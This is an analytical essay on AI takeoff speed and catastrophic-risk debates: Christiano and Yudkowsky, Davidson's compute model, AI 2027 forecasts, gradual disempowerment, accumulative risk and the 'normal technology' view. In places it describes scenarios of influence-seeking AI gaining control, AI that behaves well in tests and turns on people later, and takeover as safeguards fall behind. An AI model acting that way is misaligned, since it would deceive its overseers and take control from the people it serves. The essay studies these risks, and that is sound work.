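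In Alexander's own illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports the rise from 5 to 15 as progress on some benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, changes society completely.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure. But Yudkowsky didn't expect the abilities that mattered to show up in any of those numbers in time.

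Events since then have fit Christiano's view better on research and Yudkowsky's better on the economy. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world, and that he would not be surprised by a powerful prototype even if earlier systems had automated little research. But by 2026 AI had taken over much of the research work at leading companies, in stages that outsiders could partly follow. The world economy, however, is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year, and AI has changed the laboratories far more than it has changed economic output.

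### From Davidson's model to *AI 2027*

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson turned the continuous view into a quantitative model. In the model, an AI's capability depends on "effective compute", the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Ten times as many chips running algorithms three times as good would give thirty times the effective compute. More capable AI automates more tasks. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, describes how this automation feeds back into AI progress. Automation raises AI's economic value, which attracts investment, and speeds up work on hardware, which makes computing cheaper.

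Davidson's central prediction was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. AI significantly beyond human ability would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The slides also separate how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows, which is necessary given Yudkowsky's point about regulation.

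In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) moved the important events inside a single company. Their scenario begins in 2025 and has two endings, one in which developers race and one in which they slow down. During 2027, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, with progress accelerating as AI does more of the research. Progress is continuous, but people have months to react to changes that Davidson's central prediction spread over several years.

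The title led many readers to take 2027 as a firm forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Progress at first fell behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

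### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has since revised its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines, but its November revision was much larger.

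In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

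Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

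| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
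| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. The last method takes the 1.7-fold figure as given, although METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Its date also moves later when Lifland and colleagues require the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they have not settled why their earlier model was wrong. The forecasts are best read as evidence that a takeoff in 2027 is a serious possibility, and they are much weaker evidence about the month.

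The November revision also supports part of Yudkowsky's reply. A rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold over six months may look smooth in retrospect, but it surprised people who had built a detailed model of this process. If AI surpassed top experts before 2028 and the economy then doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test even if no trend had jumped suddenly.

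### Why continuity is not safety

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, and that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it. People could learn from systems just below the dangerous level, as Collier argued, and would have time to involve governments.

Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, finds the continuous world potentially more frightening than the sudden one. Somewhat weaker AI could change the situation before people could act on their plans for handling powerful AI. Fairly dull systems might also get out of control before any superintelligence existed, and solving that problem would not solve the later problem of controlling a superintelligence.

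*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the more basic problem as a gap between two quantities. C(t) is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, at time t. S(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap is

G(t) = C(t) − S(t)

and it widens whenever C grows faster than S (if dC/dt > dS/dt, then dG/dt > 0). Nothing in this condition requires a jump, or even acceleration. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month, while safeguards start at 50 and gain 3. The safeguards begin with 30 points to spare and lose 2 of them every month, so the margin is gone after 15 months of perfectly steady progress on both sides.

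A widening gap need not end in catastrophe, or even in inadequate control. If AI in this example levelled off after ten months, it would stand at 70 and the safeguards at 80, so the gap would have widened throughout without using up the margin. But a constant gap can be dangerous from the start if AI is already ahead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula cannot show how near the boundary is.

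Suppose a new safeguard takes nine months to design, test and install. If AI's capability doubles every twelve months, then by the time the safeguard is ready, the AI it has to contain will be about 1.7 times as capable as when work began. With a doubling time of six months, it will be 2.8 times as capable, and with three months, the pace Christiano thought might follow two earlier doublings, 8 times. Progress is continuous in all three cases, and weaker versions of the dangerous system exist throughout, but what people learn from them goes out of date much sooner when capability doubles faster.

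## The case that harm accumulates gradually

A year after *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano described a catastrophe that might have no identifiable date, which he called "going out with a whimper". His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI will help people pursue goals they can measure, such as reducing reported crime, much more than goals they actually care about, such as reducing crime itself. Police forces, companies and governments would use AI to improve their figures. For a while people would notice when the figures were misleading and change the targets, but eventually the system would become too complicated to correct. They would lose control of where society was going without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong, partly because many of them would be getting richer.

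### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh turned this kind of worry into a general hypothesis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

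Kasirzadeh treats society as a network of systems, mainly the economy, politics and the military. She asks where a disruption starts, how it spreads and whether anything pushes society back towards normal.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | one misaligned superintelligence | many AI systems, each doing local harm |
| Spread | to nearly every system at once | through particular groups of institutions, whose problems then make one another worse |
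| Why society fails to recover | the AI keeps gaining resources, and nothing checks it | each disruption leaves less capacity to deal with the next |

Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, called "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

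The scenario is coherent, but its trigger is badly chosen. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a weakened society could collapse after a fairly modest shock, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The earlier harms matter only to the extent that they make an otherwise survivable disaster unsurvivable, and she doesn't estimate how much difference they make.

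She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that the world could fail to recover, since most economies did recover.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

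In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more specific mechanism that requires neither a cyberattack nor a power-seeking AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people to function. This dependence on human work may give people more control than visible means such as voting and consumer choice, but people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

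People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for money, and the buyers have money because someone wants the work they do. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of the money goes to people, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

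States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers and police who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens, though Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its security forces would need its citizens even less than a rentier state does. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. That safeguard might fail if AI systems could keep spreading the ideology.

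Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI and shared out the proceeds, the problem would move from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Voters could still insist on the payments, but companies made rich by AI would be spending money to influence the same voters and politicians. A country that refused to hand work over to AI could fall behind countries that handed it over. Nobody has to intend the result, since each company or government is only trying to keep up.

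In a milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens. In the worst one, people eventually cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin models a similar path and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that displaced workers can still meet their needs.

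Wages might be a misleading measure of whether AI is displacing people. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI is automating the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it has automated all of them. Someone tracking wages would therefore see good news for most of the transition.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI will replace people almost completely. As long as some essential work still needed people, they could refuse to do it, and institutions would have a reason to keep them content. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The gradual story does not require a jump in capability or a hostile AI, but its worst outcomes, like those of the sudden story, still require AI that can do nearly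 everything.

### The point of no return

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of getting it back. Chileans lost such influence under military rule, but not permanently, because the dictatorship eventually ended. An accumulative risk therefore also has a threshold, which is the point when recovery becomes impossible.

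An invented example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a society's capacity to look after itself, x, starts at its maximum of 100. Each year various harms remove h points, and people can restore up to 5 per cent of x, since repairs need working institutions. Below the maximum, the yearly change is

0.05x − h

If h is 4, the break-even level is 80. After a shock that reduces capacity to 85, the society recovers, but this takes nearly thirty years. If the shock reduces capacity to 75, the society never recovers unless something else changes. Even then, it loses only a quarter of a point in the first year, and its capacity is still about 67 after twenty years.

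Suppose h had risen gradually from 4 to 4.5 before the shock. The break-even level would have risen from 80 to 90, so even the fall to 85 would have led to collapse. Accumulated harms can thus cause collapse indirectly, by raising the level below which an ordinary crisis becomes irreversible. If h goes above 5, the society declines even without a crisis.

The causes of such a risk build up gradually, but the outcome can be sudden. The situation can become irreversible in a day, and the suffering may come at once or decades later. Christiano's essay includes a version in which the suffering comes at once, which he called "going out with a bang". In this version, AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. He expected the failure to begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack,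 when society would already be vulnerable. He also warned that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

One commenter on the essay complained that its wording led readers to think no robot armies were involved. If AI comes to control the weapons, a gradual loss of influence could end in a takeover by force. The terms "decisive" and "accumulative" therefore better describe how a catastrophe comes about than how it ends.

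### Counting the parts

Accumulative risk looks easier to measure than a takeover because some of its harms are already happening. Researchers can count cyberattacks and lost jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much popular content people still create. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models. It also warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

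Measuring how these harms interact is much harder. The five groups of harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario form 26 combinations of two or more, including 10 pairs. Estimating the chance of collapse would require knowing how far each combination weakens society, and there is no record of AI-driven collapses to learn from. Even a perfect count of the yearly harm would not locate the threshold in the example above, because the threshold also depends on the repair rate. If people could repair 4.5 per cent of capacity a year instead of 5, the break-even level would be 89 instead of 80, and nobody can measure a whole society's repair rate that precisely.

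Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with different bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find. That is sensible, but monitoring gives a warning only if people know roughly which readings are dangerous. She leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among their open questions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) puts the core loop from *Gradual Disempowerment* into explicit equations, for an AI whose advice affects how much influence it has later. This makes the idea more precise, but a model of one person and an adviser is much simpler than an economy. For now, researchers can probably tell whether the components are getting worse, but not how close they are to the point of no return.

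### If AI stopped improving

Whether harm is sudden or gradual affects what would count as safety. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability of catastrophe by considering four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical limits might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban its further development, developers might align it, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that technical limits would not remove accumulative risk, because AI could stop improving and still do growing damage as more institutions came to rely on it.

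Vredenburgh uses banking as her example. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. While reserves stayed above a certain level, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules, even though the system was losing resilience throughout. This is a problem for anyone who hopes an accident will frighten governments into banning dangerous AI, because early accidents may be mild and the first severe one may come after the tipping point. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have relied more on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

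Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already covers slow catastrophes because it looks far ahead. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, it would by definition have been powerful enough to do so, and the world would never have reached a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes it somewhat less useful, because people could watch AI stop improving and still not know for centuries whether they had reached the kind of plateau that keeps them safe.

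Vredenburgh also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. The principle roughly tells decision-makers to avoid options with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Each new AI system adds little risk and brings real benefits, so the principle would permit it. Only someone who considered all the decisions together would see a reason to stop. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics, but argue that a careful decision-maker would take into account that each year's development makes later development harder to reverse. At some point the total risk would cross the principle's limit and require a ban. They say this holds "at least in ideal". In practice, somebody would still have to recognise the limit before society passed it.

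### Would people notice and resist?

The most natural objection to all these accounts is that societies usually notice slow harms and correct them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating people as passive. He argues that every feedback loop in their scenarios makes matters worse, although people have often fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

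The accusation is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk shows repeated local recoveries as risk rises, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts at correction at length and argue that they will often fail. The historical examples also don't show that resistance works. The Luddites did not stop the machines, and Cappelen and colleagues, answering a different critic, know of no good case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation. The closest case they find is New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, which is still in force and was inspired partly by worries about automation.

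Gradual harm is also easy to overlook. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rushing to help visibly collapsing industries while people's role in the economy shrinks unnoticed. Governments did act on one gradual harm, damage to the ozone layer, by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons, but scientists had first traced that damage to a single group of chemicals with few makers. People's loss of influence has no such single cause, and it weakens their ability to correct it.

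Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that corrected their mistakes in time have survived to find that record reassuring. His more original claim is that fear of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in politics large enough to redirect or stop AI development. If he is right, people would interrupt the slow decline, quite possibly through sudden and violent conflict. His objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth than to doubt that it would be dangerous.

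### Unreliable AI and slow harm

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's AI can do remarkable things but not dependably, and that this weakness makes a takeover unlikely and slower harm more likely. Any takeover, he reasons, would need AI to carry out a long plan without a serious mistake. A model that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.8 per cent of the time, but in all four only 41 per cent of the time. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right on a single attempt 78 per cent of the time, but on five in a row only 29 per cent of the time.

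Companies deal with unreliable AI by limiting how much it does on its own. In a study of working AI agents that Skorburg cites, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. He expects that most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work to suit it, much as Waymo began its driverless taxi service in sunny suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid. He worries that these changes will be hard to reverse, and considers them the most plausible route to an existential catastrophe.

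His arithmetic supports the first half of the argument only if a single failure would expose the AI. An AI that could fail unnoticed and try again would benefit from the 99.8 per cent figure. The protection could also disappear quickly as AI becomes more reliable. A twenty-step plan succeeds about 1 per cent of the time if each step is 80 per cent likely to work, but 82 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent likely to work. Skorburg accepts that the gap between capability and reliability will close.

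The claim that the handovers are hard to undo needs more evidence. A company that checks its AI every few steps still employs people who know how to do the work, and could go back to relying on them. The danger grows when the AI becomes dependable enough for the company to let those people go. By then, unreliability would no longer do much to prevent a takeover either, so the risks of gradual harm and takeover may rise together.

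## The case that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect companies to take decades to trust AI with their work. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still think AI will transform the economy. But they doubt that it will do so suddenly, because people have to put a technology to use before it can do much good or harm. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probability to it.

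### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or a company's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. Methods can improve very quickly, but the improvement affects the economy only after the later stages.

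Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention depends on the cost of computing and on whether researchers explore enough ideas. AI researchers have often concentrated on popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The limits on invention are less certain than those on the other stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

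AI applications take longest where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn the work separately in each industry. Learning more about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies won't let anyone speed up at will.

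Then people have to adopt the product. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Electricity also took nearly 40 years from Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity figures, since factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around it.

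Narayanan and Kapoor aren't convinced that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. In remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan pointed out that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users had been using its more capable "thinking" models on a given day.

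### Would self-improvement be an exception?

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in the original essay, which surprised their critics. They explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025): many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system with a better algorithm would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish and hospitals to reorganise.

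AI's effect depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose it makes invention ten times faster but does not speed up the other stages.

| | Typical industry | AI company using its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2 years | 2 years |
| Application | 3 years | 3 months |
| Adoption | 15 years | 3 months |
| Total | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| Total with invention ten times faster | 18.2 years | 8 months |

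The AI company saves nearly three-quarters of the time, compared with less than a tenth for the typical industry, so it can start the next round sooner.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion elsewhere would not hold back AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use AI. These companies are the most important adopters in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, followed by governments and the military. Once one of them had a superintelligence, the company could use it to clear other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

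The group also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that cars needed may show only how much data today's AI needs to learn. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less trial and error, and nobody has shown that AI must stay less efficient. This is a good objection to treating any past delay as a fixed limit, but it is weaker for clinical trials, which take years partly because researchers must wait to see how patients fare.

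Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is compatible with very fast adoption inside AI companies, where staff can test a change immediately and most failures do little harm. Their case against an intelligence explosion there depends on a further claim, that AI cannot become generally capable without long experience of the outside world. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is much more about this claim than about how quickly organizations such as hospitals adopt software.

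### The cautious and the reckless

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may not have a good AI tool for sepsis, but in one study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions' approval. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. When the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

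These figures are consistent with the ones about working hours, because a doctor who checks one treatment plan a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours. Hours are probably the better guide to job losses, but a government official could get a bad policy from a chatbot in a single session.

People can misuse AI before it has spread widely. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their economic argument but worries about what happens if they are wrong, particularly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They reply that their case on misuse rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also left military AI out of the original essay, and the AI Futures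 Project objects that any account of an AI arms race must include it. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong argument about the economy but a fairly weak one about war or terrorism.

Even in the economy, slow early effects may not predict later ones. *AI is not normal technology* says that impacts may arrive gradually "at first" even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

### Speculative risk

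Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was already on course to hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

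They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They argue that a robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important. They regard deception, in which an AI behaves well in tests and turns on people later, as an engineering problem that better AI can also help detect.

The AI Futures Project calls the category incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 per cent and a quarter above 40 per cent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put each risk at 0 or 100 per cent. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody knows whether it will.

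The group's more important objection is that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its exponential growth. The other noted that the world usually changes slowly and that the bad scenarios depended on unproven assumptions, but the people who waited for proof acted too late.

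This is right but incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty about speculative risks, which is roughly how astronomers dealt with YR4. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and knew which measurements would answer the question. Misalignment researchers have neither advantage, and if MIRI is right that an AI might behave well until it could win, the decisive observation could come too late to use.

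### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can forecast AI's dangers and reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, so they want policies that would help in many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working. It includes reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, screening orders for synthetic biology, and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security holes before attackers do.

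They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Powerful AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If governments relied on restricting access and a cheaper training method then made the restrictions ineffective, the damage would be greater because it would come all at once. In the earlier attacker example, nonproliferation is the single wall and resilience is the hundred separate defences.

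The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures but doubts that spreading AI more widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. A government that wanted to tighten sanctions quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Defensive AI also doesn't help against misaligned AI if it is misaligned itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Most of the policies they propose meet this standard, but promoting open models does not, and they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They suggest promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable as long as changing course remains possible, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

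They also concede that governments are bad at building resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate for years, whereas restricting AI companies may need only an executive order. Resilience also cannot help a society recover from a harm that destroys its ability to recover. Stronger defences might prevent an AI takeover, but recovery plans would not help if the takeover were permanent.

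### What the two camps agreed in 2025

In July 2025 a workshop brought together people from both camps to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised to find hardly any. In November Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk, written with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had organised the effort.

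Much of the agreement depends on how they define "strong AGI", which is AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until that arrives, they all expect AI to be a normal technology. They think that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will hold the process back, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They agree that AI will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, because it would also be better than people at moving on to whatever work remained.

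They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic, since outsiders could neither oversee it nor coordinate a response. They wanted outsiders to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents at the companies. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that developers should not rely on it as their only defence, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

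The remaining differences were large. *AI 2027* predicted that strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan thought nobody could build it in a laboratory, because it would need a long feedback loop with the real world. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also trusted other methods of control to manage AI, while *AI 2027* predicted that those methods would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

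This agreement was useful, but it was partly about definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed, but they did not treat that as a serious prospect.

### How the predictions have fared

The joint essay described it as possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would saturate all the main benchmarks then in use, matching or beating human experts. That now looks likely, and on some tests it has happened early. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent on puzzles that people could solve. According to ARC Prize, which makes the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had by November scored 100 per cent with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard version. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Anthropic reported 74.2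 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so scores on that test can still rise.

This is weak evidence for either camp, because both expected it. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued all along that benchmarks are a poor guide to practical usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge, but lawyers spend much of their time on judgements that are hard to test in an exam.

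The six authors were much less successful at predicting discovery. They thought that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Ten months later, OpenAI published a proof that its AI had found, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for about 90 years, and the prize for settling it was $1 million (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

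About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem in parallel, and the proof checker Lean verified the result, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The agents took 88 hours, Hindustan Times reported in *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century without a break.

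It is less certain that this was an *independent* discovery than that the proof is correct. People chose the problem and built the system. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If Buckmaster is right, an important idea came from people.

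OpenAI's proof also applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge's work looks more like the future Narayanan predicts, in which AI amplifies what skilled people can do.

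Even so, the shared prediction that AI would still lack this ability in 2029 underestimated AI, at least in mathematics. The dispute over where one method came from doesn't change that. Someone could defend the forecast by saying that mathematics isn't science, but that would surely have been a surprising reading in 2025. AI has not yet shown the same independence in fields where researchers must wait for experiments.

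### What the proof does to each side

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They said this in advance, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse. But it means their theory can be tested only at the later stages, application and diffusion, where evidence arrives slowly.

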